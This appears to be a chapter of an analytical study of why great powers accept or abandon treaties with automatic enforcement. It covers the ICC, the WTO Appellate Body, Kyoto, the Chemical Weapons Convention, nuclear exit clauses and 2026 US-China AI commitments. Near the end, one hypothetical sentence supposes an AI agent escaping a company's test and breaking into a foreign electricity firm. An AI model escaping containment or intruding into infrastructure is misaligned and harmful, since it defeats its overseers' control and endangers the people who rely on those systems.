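A state that joins accepts the court's jurisdiction, its power to try cases, and the court does not need the state's consent again for each case. The United Nations' *Statute of Court Adopted by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998) describes three ways to start an investigation. A member can refer a situation to the prosecutor, the Security Council can refer one, or the prosecutor can act alone under Article 15. A prosecutor who acts alone does not need any government's approval, but must persuade a panel of judges that there is a reasonable basis to proceed. If the judges refuse, the prosecutor can return with new evidence.

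The court can act if the crime took place on a member's territory or if the suspect is a member's national. During the Rome conference, the United States proposed requiring both, but it would have settled for requiring the consent of the suspect's own state.

| Place of the crime | Suspect's nationality | Rome Statute | American proposal | American fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
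| Member | Nonmember | Yes | No | No |
| Nonmember | Member | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nonmember | Nonmember | No | No | No |

The table leaves out Council referrals, which can cover any state, and nonmembers that voluntarily accept jurisdiction. The whole dispute between Washington and the majority is about the second row, where the court can try Norland's soldiers for war crimes committed in a member state even though Norland has stayed out of the treaty.

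David Scheffer, who led the American delegation, thought this produced perverse results. In his *Opening Statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (Scheffer, 1998), he pointed out that most atrocities happen inside one country. A dictator whose state never joins and who kills only his own people is safe from prosecution by the court unless the Security Council acts, while a foreign peacekeeper in a member state can be prosecuted. He also argued that ratification would mean little if a treaty could reach states that had not ratified it.

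Defenders of the court usually reply that any state may try foreigners for crimes on its own soil, and that the members have only passed that power to a shared court. Human Rights Watch's *Stop Threatening International Court US Officials Told* (1998) added that the United States already belonged to treaties that allow such prosecutions without the consent of the suspect's government. This is convincing as law, but it does not address the political worry, because a government can bargain over a prosecution more easily with another government than with an independent prosecutor.

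The later stages are much less automatic. The court has no police, so members must arrest suspects, and some don't. Mongolia received the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in 2024, and Hungary received the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in 2025, although the court had issued arrest warrants for both men. The great powers were therefore objecting to a court that could open a case without their permission but could not arrest suspects itself.

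### The flexibility on offer

The treaty forbids reservations, but it limits a state's exposure in other ways, most importantly by giving priority to national courts. The court must leave a case to a state that is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it, so a country with working military courts can usually keep its soldiers from being tried at the ICC. In 2020 the prosecutor found reason to believe that British troops had committed war crimes in Iraq, but closed the inquiry without concluding that Britain was unwilling to prosecute.

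The ICC's judges, rather than the state concerned, decide whether a national investigation is genuine. In trade law, the United States claims that it can judge for itself whether the security exception applies.

Article 16 lets the Security Council stop an investigation or prosecution for 12 months at a time. A 1994 draft by the UN's International Law Commission would have required the Council's permission before the court could take up a situation that the Council was already handling. One permanent member could have used its veto to block a case under that draft, whereas under Article 16 it can use its veto to block a deferral. The change resembles the WTO's move to reverse consensus.

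In 2002 the United States threatened to end the UN peacekeeping mission in Bosnia, and the UN Security Council responded by deferring any cases against peacekeepers from states outside the Rome Statute for a year. The Council renewed the deferral in 2003. In 2004, after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq became public, the United States could not find enough votes to renew it again and gave up.

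Article 124 lets a joining state refuse jurisdiction for seven years over war crimes allegedly committed by its nationals or on its territory. Scheffer had asked for a ten-year period that also covered crimes against humanity. Afterwards, a state could have accepted full jurisdiction, left the treaty, or sought an amendment to extend its protection. He told the Senate that the Security Council's permanent members had agreed to this arrangement but other governments had not.

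Only three states have used Article 124. France did so when it ratified in 2000, and gave up the protection in 2008, about a year early. Colombia, then fighting a civil war, used all seven years. Ukraine invoked the article for its own nationals when it joined during its war with Russia, with effect from January 2025. All three had troops in combat or expected to, so they were the kind of government the drafters wrote the clause for. No one knows whether any of them would have stayed out without it. Mexico said in Rome that it might need the clause, but later joined without using it.

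Aggression is the use of armed force by one state against another in clear violation of the UN Charter, and only leaders can be guilty of it. The Rome conference could not agree on a definition, so members of the International Criminal Court added one to the *Rome Statute* in 2010. Under the amended statute, a member can opt out of the court's jurisdiction over aggression by filing a declaration. Nationals of nonmembers are exempt unless the UN Security Council refers the case.

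Nonmembers thus got the protection for aggression that the United States had wanted for every crime. None of the four great powers joined afterwards, but this is weak evidence that they could not be persuaded, since a state gets the exemption by staying out. The exemption raises O, the value of remaining outside in the joining condition. A concession meant to bring states in has to be worth more to members than to nonmembers.

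In July 2025 the members met in New York to review the court's rules on aggression, which exempt nonmembers. Germany, Costa Rica, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu had proposed removing the exemption by bringing aggression into line with the other crimes. France and the United Kingdom were among those that resisted, and the members put off the question until another special session in 2029. The court therefore still cannot try Russian leaders for the decision to invade Ukraine, although it can try them for war crimes there. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to create a separate tribunal for the crime of aggression.

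### What the four governments objected to in 1998

The conference adopted the treaty by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The vote was not recorded by country, but the American Society of International Law's *Results of the Rome Conference for an International Criminal Court* lists the United States and China among the seven opponents. India abstained, according to Frontline's *India and the ICC* (2001). Russia told the conference that it could support the compromise.

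Readers can use the United Nations records of the final session to separate objections about who can start a case, and against whom, from objections to the list of crimes.

| State | Objections to the trigger | Objections to the crimes | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Jurisdiction over nonmembers, the independent prosecutor, the 12-month limit on deferrals | Aggression needs a prior finding by the Council; terrorism and drug crimes should stay out | Signed in 2000, never ratified |
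| China | Jurisdiction without state consent, weak checks on the prosecutor | Definitions go beyond customary law and cover internal conflicts | Never signed |
| Russia | Missing provisions on jurisdiction and the prosecutor, the 12-month limit | Only the Council should determine aggression | Signed in 2000, withdrew its signature in 2016 |
| India | The Council's powers to refer cases, block them and bind nonmembers | Nuclear weapons missing from the banned list | Never signed |

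Israel's stated objection was only to the crimes the treaty covered. Its delegate said he could have voted for the treaty if it had not listed the transfer of a country's own population into occupied territory as a war crime. Changing the prosecutor's powers would not have resolved that objection.

The United States cared most about what would trigger the Court's jurisdiction. Scheffer was largely satisfied with the definitions of war crimes and crimes against humanity, which he listed among his delegation's achievements. Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that he warned before the final vote that Washington would "actively oppose this Court" unless its view of jurisdiction prevailed. His complaint about aggression was also partly about the trigger, because requiring the Security Council to find aggression first would have given the United States a veto.

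China objected to both. It rejected the court's jurisdiction over internal conflicts, so a different prosecutor alone would not have won its support. It also objected to the conference's decision to vote, warning that adopting a convention by vote would not guarantee universal participation.

India objected to the Security Council's power over the court. Its delegate, Dilip Lahiri, argued that Council members that had not joined the court could use it against other states that had not joined. India has no veto, so the Council's power to refer cases would have left it exposed while protecting the five permanent members. India had also opposed an independent prosecutor earlier in the conference. Fear of prosecution does not easily explain its complaint about nuclear weapons, because India was asking the conference to make their use a crime two months after testing them itself. In 2014, its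 deputy ambassador to the UN still gave the Council's powers as a main reason for staying out, in the *Statement by Ambassador Bhagwant Singh Bishnoi*.

Russia had the mildest objections and signed the treaty. It withdrew its signature in November 2016, two days after the court's prosecutor described the situation in Crimea as an international armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine. By then Russia had become a likely target of the court, though the treaty's text was the same as when Russia signed it.

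The other governments in Rome could have accepted the American terms but chose not to. A motion to take no action on the American amendment passed by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions, and a similar motion on two Indian amendments passed by 114 to 16. When Lahiri urged the conference to seek the widest acceptance, Richard Dicker of Human Rights Watch answered that "the price of wide participation should not be the quality of the court". Supporters of the landmine ban had reasoned the same way a year earlier.

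### When the Security Council held the trigger

If the great powers disliked the prosecutor's independence more than the court itself, we would expect them to be willing to use the court through the Security Council, where three of them have a veto. The Council has voted on whether to refer three states that had not joined the court: Sudan (over the killings in Darfur), Libya and Syria.

| Proposed referral | United States | China | Russia | India | Result |
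|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darfur, March 2005 | Abstained | Abstained | For | Not on the Council | Passed, 11 to 0 |
| Libya, February 2011 | For | For | For | For | Passed, 15 to 0 |
| Syria, May 2014 | For | Against | Against | Not on the Council | Vetoed, 13 to 2 |

China and the United States could each have vetoed the Darfur referral. China let it pass, although it said that it would have preferred trials in Sudanese courts and could not accept jurisdiction over a nonmember against that country's will. Six years later it voted for the Libya referral. Both referrals concerned violence inside a single country, which China had said in 1998 the court should not judge. China evidently did not object strongly enough to block the court from judging such violence in other countries.

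Both successful referrals also contained an exemption. If a nonmember other than Sudan or Libya sent personnel on an authorised operation in either country, only that nonmember could try them. The American delegation had failed to get this protection in Rome, but the Council controlled the terms of the two referrals and included it.

The votes are evidence that the trigger mattered, but other factors may also explain them. Sudan and Libya had no powerful protector at the time, whereas Syria had Russia. Permanent members also give up nothing by voting to refer another state, because they can veto any referral that targets their own officials. The votes therefore cannot show whether these members would accept a politically controlled trigger that could be used against them. India is the closest test case because it has no veto. It voted for the Libyan referral, after saying that it would have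 preferred a more gradual approach, but it has not joined the court.

### Why some exposed states joined

Beth Simmons and Allison Danner argue in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (2010) that some governments join the ICC because of the threat of prosecution. A government in a civil war may want to convince its opponents that it will stop committing atrocities, but if its courts are weak, nobody will believe the promise. Joining the ICC makes the promise more credible because it makes future atrocities riskier for the government's own leaders.

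This reverses the sign of expected penalties (P) in the joining condition. Part of P benefits a government that needs to be believed, and an escape clause would reduce that benefit.

Simmons and Danner tested the argument with a hazard model, which estimates how a state's characteristics affect its chance of ratifying at any given time if it has not yet done so. They asked whether the effect of a recent civil war depended on how well domestic institutions held leaders to account. Peaceful states with little to fear and states with recent civil wars and weak institutions ratified most readily. States that had fought civil wars but had stronger institutions were more reluctant, which fits the theory because they had other ways to make a promise believable. Ratification was also associated with pauses in fighting, though governments that already wanted peace may have been the ones that ratified.

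Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin disputed the result for violent states in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court* (2013). Using several statistical methods, they found that democracies with little internal violence were most likely to join, and that nondemocracies with weak courts and a violent past tended to stay away. On their reading, the court has the selection problem Downs described. The two studies agree about peaceful democracies but disagree about the governments the court was most meant to restrain.

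Neither study explains the great powers well, because both are mainly about violence within states and count each state once. The United States is a democracy with strong courts, so it would be expected to join easily, but its main exposure to prosecution comes from its forces abroad.

The Iraq war shows why a great power might prefer to stay outside the Rome Statute. The International Criminal Court could examine British soldiers in Iraq because Britain had joined, but it could not examine American soldiers there because neither Iraq nor the United States was a member. Afghanistan is a member, so Americans there were exposed anyway, and in 2020 the court's judges authorised an investigation that covered them. Staying out gave the United States partial protection, and it used its power to get more. In the 2000s it signed about a hundred agreements with other governments not to hand over each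 other's nationals to the court, and Congress restricted military aid to members that refused to sign.

The United States could press members for protection without joining, which largely explains why Article 124 did not bring it in. Washington mostly wanted permanent relief as a nonmember, and the clause offered only temporary relief to members. In an interview broadcast by Democracy Now! in 2000, Scheffer said that the United States would not join for years because of the Senate and was seeking only to protect its forces in the meantime.

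### Sanctions and withdrawals since 2025

The pressure on members has since become much heavier. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order authorising sanctions on the court's officials. By October 2026 his administration had sanctioned prosecutors, nine judges, three Palestinian rights groups and a UN human rights expert, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026). On 9 October the administration sanctioned the court itself. JNS's *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026) reports that the Treasury issued licences letting the court keep operating for 180 days. According to Van den Berg, the sanctions take effect on 7 April 2027.

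Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." ETV Bharat's *US Hits International Criminal Court With Sweeping Sanctions* (2026) reports that he expects American allies to restrain the court. The administration also objects to the warrant for Netanyahu, whose country is not a member. Head Topics' *ICC States Prepare Response to 2027 US Sanctions on War Crimes Tribunal* reports that it wants the court to try only nationals of member states. This was Scheffer's fallback position in 1998.

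China and Russia have moved closer to the same view. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) describes a summit declaration in which Chinese, Russian and American leaders expressed concern for state consent and officials' immunity, and said that such courts should not "abuse their jurisdiction".

Several members have also tried to leave. Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Before 2025, only Burundi (2017) and the Philippines (2019) had completed it. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving. Venezuela followed in July 2026 and accused the court of geographic bias, according to Euronews' *Venezuela kilép a Nemzetközi Büntetőbíróságból* (2026). Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* cites an Associated Press count of seven announced withdrawals within a year, and diplomats who say the United States and Russia are lobbying states to leave.

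Hungary gave notice of withdrawal in June 2025 under Viktor Orbán, who had announced the decision during Netanyahu's visit. The withdrawal would have taken effect on 2 June 2026, but the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, reversed it, as The Brussels Times' *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC* reports. Parliament repealed the withdrawal law by 133 votes to 37, according to Gamereactor's *Hungary decides to stay as a member of the International Criminal Court*. Gambia also reversed its withdrawal during the notice year, in 2017, after a change of government. A notice period can therefore keep a country in a treaty if the government that wanted to leave loses power before the period ends.

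Leaving the Rome Statute does not cancel liability for acts committed while a country was a member. The trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, opened on 30 November 2026, more than seven years after his government withdrew the country from the treaty.

The court's members began their annual meeting on the same day. Infokava reports that diplomats were discussing, among other things, ending the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state, and Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026) warned that the court could be "hollowed out". Head Topics, however, reports that diplomats had no concrete amendment to discuss and were considering only a clarification of when the court may intervene. A formal change could not meet the American deadline, because a vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest. It would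 need the support of two thirds of the members, or 84 states. Seven eighths, or 110, would then have to ratify the amendment, which would take effect a year later.

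## Automatic enforcement that great powers accepted, and how they left it

The United States stayed out of a criminal court that could open cases without its permission, but a few years earlier it had helped create a trade court whose rulings it could not block. The table compares that trade court with three other arrangements involving great powers, starting with the most automatic.

| Arrangement | Who finds a violation | What follows |
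|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | A committee's enforcement branch | A deduction fixed in advance |
| WTO dispute settlement | A panel, then an appeals body | Retaliation by the injured state, unless every member objects |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The members, after inspections that are hard to block | Whatever penalty the members vote for |
| Nuclear arms treaties | Each party judges the other | Consultation, or the other party leaves |

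### What the United States gained from binding trade rulings

Under the GATT, an accused country could block a complaint at any stage, from the appointment of a panel to the approval of retaliation. Members approved retaliation only once in the GATT's history, according to *A Domestic Logic for International Delegation* (Thompson 2010).

Since 1995 a WTO complaint has moved forward at each stage unless every member opposes it. A panel, usually of three experts, judges the complaint. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and assigns three judges to each case. A government that loses gets a reasonable time to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If it neither complies nor agrees on compensation, the complainant may withdraw trade concessions worth as much as the harm. In exchange, WTO rules forbid members to declare one another in violation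 or to retaliate on their own authority.

The United States led this change, which is surprising because a country with a huge import market can usually win a trade dispute by threatening to close that market. The American government explained its reasons in the International Trade Administration's *WTO Statement of Administrative Action (Dispute Settlement Understanding)*. The United States had used the GATT procedure more than any other country, and other governments had often delayed its cases or blocked the rulings. The statement also stresses that no panel can order the United States to change its laws. A government that loses can change its law, offer compensation, or do nothing and accept retaliation.

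Because a government may do nothing, the penalty resembles what a government gives up to use an escape clause. A smaller country's retaliation may affect only a tiny share of American trade. Some scholars conclude that WTO members designed the system to allow such departures from the rules. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, objects that these scholars inferred this purpose from the rules without studying the negotiations.

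Elsig and Eckhardt (2015) use archives and interviews with negotiators to argue that the positions of the United States and the European Community grew out of their experience in GATT disputes during the 1980s.

| Record in the 1980s | United States | European Community |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints brought | 39 | 26 |
| Rulings won as complainant | 94 percent | 83 percent |
| Losing defendants that then complied | 93 percent | 80 percent |
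| Rulings won as defendant | 33 percent | 8 percent |
| Own compliance after losing | 60 percent | 92 percent |

The percentages imply that other countries ignored only one ruling in America's favour, while the United States ignored four against it. On that count alone, the United States had more to lose than gain from strict enforcement. But the count excludes delays, which angered American negotiators most. The Community had long held up adverse rulings on pasta, canned fruit and citrus. The chief American negotiator also expected his country to be mostly a complainant in future.

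Other governments accepted automatic rulings for a different reason. They hoped a stronger legal system would restrain the United States, where a 1988 law encouraged unilateral attacks on foreign trade barriers.

Thompson offers a domestic explanation, arguing that binding rulings strengthened the president against a more protectionist Congress. Elsig and Eckhardt reply that, if so, the American position should have shifted after Congress passed the 1988 law, but it did not. Their interviews with negotiators are more direct evidence, but they took place some fifteen years later, and the negotiators may not have known or admitted every motive.

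The United States was much less enthusiastic about the Appellate Body. Canada suggested a standing review tribunal in 1989, as a check on panel rulings that might soon become binding. American negotiators worried that appeals would slow the process down. Almost everyone expected appeals to be rare, but they turned out to be common.

### How the United States disabled the Appellate Body

For years the system seemed to restrain even its most powerful member. The United States lost the Appellate Body's first case, to Brazil and Venezuela, and complied with the ruling. As late as 2010, Thompson wrote that the system worked effectively and that American trade officials were satisfied with its objectivity.

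By then the Appellate Body had repeatedly ruled against a method the United States used to calculate antidumping duties. Suppose a foreign firm charges $500 for a tonne of steel at home, and sells one tonne in America for $400 and another for $600. On average it is not dumping. American officials counted the dumping margin on the second sale as zero instead of letting it offset the first, so the firm appeared to dump by $100 on sales of $1,000, or 10 percent. In the joining condition, these rulings reduced F, the value of the escape options, for a government that relied heavily on antidumping.

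The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) accuses the judges of departing from the text members had agreed on. Defenders of the judges point to vague treaty language and scarce resources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. Both accounts may be right. Judges have to fill gaps in a vague text, and because members decide by consensus, a member that disliked a reading could rarely get it corrected.

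Reverse consensus covers rulings and retaliation, but appointing judges still requires ordinary consensus. Under the rules, vacancies "shall be filled as they arise", but there is no way to fill one over a member's objection. The Obama administration blocked individual judges, and the first Trump administration blocked all appointments. As Bearce and colleagues note, only one judge was left by December 2019, and hearing an appeal requires three.

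This gave every losing government its old veto back. Members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to an empty court stays pending indefinitely. Lawyers call these appeals "into the void", and the WTO's legal director has counted 25 of them, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

The United States has made such appeals itself. In February 2026 it appealed a ruling against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, in a case brought by China. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States also blocked a proposal to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies that month, for the 95th time.

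The 102nd attempt failed on 24 November 2026, although 132 members supported the proposal. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records the American claim that the judges had created new rights and obligations in 56 instances. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) objects on grounds of sovereignty that the United States must not become subject to rules that Congress has not approved.

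At the November meeting the United States also objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent. It can block the request only once. If Brazil asks again, the panel goes ahead unless every member opposes it. The United States cannot stop the case, but if it loses, it can stop the ruling from taking effect. Members have discussed making panel rulings final, which would remove that option.

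Other large traders have rebuilt much of the appeals system that the United States disabled. China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to an arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between participants. Its 62 members account for 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. China's membership is evidence that great powers do not always resist binding rulings, although the arrangement does not cover China's disputes with the United States.

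### Kyoto's fixed penalty and Paris without one

The Kyoto Protocol's penalty, a deduction of 1.3 tonnes for each excess tonne, was more automatic than anything in the WTO, but it hardly threatened any great power. China had no emission target, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Russia's target was its 1990 level, and its emissions had fallen far below that when the Soviet economy collapsed.

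The penalty does not explain the American refusal. In July 1997, before governments had finished the treaty, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without setting commitments for developing countries in the same period. President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in March 2001, and negotiators agreed on the 1.3-tonne rule only later that year.

His decision gave other reluctant states more bargaining power. Kyoto could take effect only if industrialised countries that produced at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions joined. The United States accounted for about 36 percent and Russia for about 17, so without the United States, Russia could block the treaty alone. Russia, Japan and Canada then won generous credits for carbon absorbed by forests. Thompson's study of the climate talks finds that uncertainty explains much of the flexibility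 in the 1997 text, but self-interest and bargaining power explain what governments added afterwards.

Canada is not a great power, but its exit from the Kyoto Protocol shows how a state can avoid even a fixed penalty. It had promised to cut emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. The government estimated that buying enough allowances to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the first target period ended and before anyone could calculate its excess emissions.

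Drafters can prevent this. Helfer notes that some bilateral investment treaties protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends. Kyoto had no rule that kept a departing state responsible for its excess emissions. Even with such a rule, Kyoto would have needed a way to collect, because the deduction came from a future allowance that a country could refuse. Japan and Russia did this when they stayed in the treaty but took no target for the second period.

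The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped penalties. Each country sets its own target, and the compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Nearly every state joined, including China, India, Russia and the United States. Just before governments adopted the agreement by consensus, American negotiators had "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence on rich countries' targets, because a binding target might have required Senate approval.

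Removing penalties made it easier for one American president to join the Paris Agreement, but the next president still withdrew. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the UN climate convention, the agreement's parent treaty.

### Chemical weapons: strong inspection, weak penalties

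The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned the production, stockpiling and use of these weapons since 1997. Its inspectors routinely visit declared military sites and commercial chemical plants. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not:

1. The member sends its request and its reasons to the treaty organisation's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council.
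2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. This takes three quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.
3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours.
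4. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours. The host may cover equipment, put away documents and limit which rooms the inspectors enter, but it must then make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in other ways.

No great power can veto such an inspection, so the procedure is nearly as automatic as reverse consensus. The penalties are not automatic, because members have to vote to suspend a violator's rights or recommend collective measures. They can also refer grave cases to the UN Security Council, where all three great powers have a veto. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights despite Russia's opposition. When the United States and Russia missed the final deadline in 2012 for destroying their declared stocks, the other members let them continue without a penalty. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

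No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has accused Russia and others of violations. An accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence, and the accused has several days to remove evidence. If inspectors then find nothing, the accused looks innocent. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the organisation to identify the poison but did not demand access to a Russian laboratory. Like rare punishment, the lack of requests is ambiguous, because the procedure may deter cheating or governments may find it too risky to use.

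The United States also limited what it had accepted. The convention forbids reservations to its articles, but the Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval. One bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. Congress's 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention does not give its members. If another country ever demanded a challenge inspection on American soil, the president could have to choose between using this power and complying with the treaty.

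### Nuclear treaties and the right to leave

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted even closer inspection in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. For 13 years, each could keep inspectors at the gates of a missile plant on the other's territory. But the treaty had no court or penalties. If one side cheated, the other could complain, respond in kind or leave.

Major nuclear treaties since 1963 have let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Helfer calls exit clauses a kind of insurance policy. All else being equal, they attract more members and let negotiators agree on deeper commitments, but they also let states leave, or credibly threaten to, when compliance becomes inconvenient. Because the clause is standard in these treaties, comparing them cannot show whether the superpowers would have signed without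 it.

| Treaty | Who gave notice | Stated reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | United States, December 2001 | Missile threats from terrorists and hostile states | Ended June 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | United States, February 2019 | A Russian missile that broke the range limit | Ended August 2019 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | North Korea, March 1993 and January 2003 | Military exercises and pressure over inspections | Status still disputed |

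The two American withdrawals served different purposes. In 2001 the United States wanted to build missile defences that the ABM Treaty prohibited, and it did not accuse Russia of cheating. In 2019 it withdrew from the INF Treaty in response to an alleged violation, which Russia denied. Leaving was the strongest penalty available under that treaty, and it also freed the United States to build missiles of its own.

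North Korea, which is not a great power, used withdrawal as a threat. It gave the required three months' notice in 1993, then suspended the process one day before the withdrawal took effect. The next year the United States promised to arrange two nuclear reactors and supplies of fuel oil if North Korea froze its nuclear programme. After that deal collapsed, North Korea announced in 2003 that it needed only one more day's notice to leave. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The episode fits Helfer's warning about opportunistic exit, though North Korea had broken its inspection duties before it threatened to leave.

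New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The parties stopped them in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, complaining that sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no right to suspend, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia gave up verification but said that it would keep to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

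### Verification, penalties and exit

Across these cases, great powers accepted intrusive inspection more readily than penalties they could not stop. After an inspection, a government with a veto or enough allies can still influence what happens in response to the findings. The Rome Statute fits the pattern, since the United States objected most to a prosecutor it could not control.

The pattern has exceptions. The United States accepted binding trade rulings for almost 25 years, and China still accepts them from most of its large trading partners. Inspection has not always lasted either, for example under New START. Great powers also left treaties that had no automatic penalties, including the ABM Treaty and the Paris Agreement. Automatic enforcement is therefore only one reason great powers leave treaties, and a change of government or military plans can be enough to make them leave.

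Four cases are also too few to support a general rule. The United States is central to all of them, so the pattern may partly reflect its Senate, its changes of president and its unusual power to do without agreements. The cases also differ in subject as well as in enforcement. Penalties suit trade, where states can withdraw and restore benefits in small amounts, but a state that discovers a secret weapons programme may have no proportionate response. The comparison therefore cannot show whether great powers would reject automatic penalties in arms control because the penalties are automatic or because they suit arms control badly.

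The WTO is the most informative case because the United States first accepted its automatic enforcement system and later disabled it without leaving. Withdrawal would have required six months' notice and ended US rights under every WTO agreement. The United States instead blocked the appointment of judges, which required no notice and let it keep its membership and its right to bring complaints. A count of members would not reveal that the enforcement they had agreed to no longer worked against a government determined to avoid it.

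## What the major AI powers have accepted so far

Great powers have let foreign inspectors into missile plants and chemical factories, but the United States and China have not accepted inspections of their AI work or penalties for it. They have agreed to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to an American account, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Stricter AI rules exist elsewhere, but they either leave out military uses or apply only to companies.

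| Commitment | Whom it covers | Who judges a violation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | Nobody | Nothing |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | The two governments, by a spoken understanding | Nobody | Nothing |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Nobody, though the parties discuss one another's reports | Consultation |
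| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | An outside auditor | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Mainly companies that supply or use AI in the European Union | The European Commission or national authorities | Fines, which courts can review |

### The dialogue and the incident channel

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would discuss how to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", Semafor reported. China's foreign ministry confirmed that month that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

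The two governments announced the results when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), commits them to a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and to "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese account added that the two countries could jointly prevent misuse and that AI "must be kept under human control".

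Bessent gave more detail about the plan in prepared remarks on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The channel would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about their differences.

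Such a channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese electricity firm. A quick call from Washington might persuade Beijing that it was an accident and not an attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Nobody can accuse a government of failing to call if there is no published rule on when it must.

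An assessment in War on the Rocks (2026), a security policy magazine, reached a similar conclusion about the September steps. It classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they have no verification or enforcement mechanisms and would not restrain AI innovation in either country. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation. The article's main precedent for the September steps is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973.

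A hotline doesn't need a penalty, because neither side gains by letting an accident turn into a war. In this respect it is more like the agreement on how ships signal an emergency than the herring treaty, so the managerial school's preference for transparency over sanctions suits it well. But a working hotline would be little evidence of whether either government would keep a promise it could gain by breaking.

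### What came of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters in Washington that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

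The Chinese account was also general. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper citing the official news agency, reported that Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

Bessent gave the most specific account, in a television interview on 20 November. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included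 the agreement, so no text shows which version the leaders meant.

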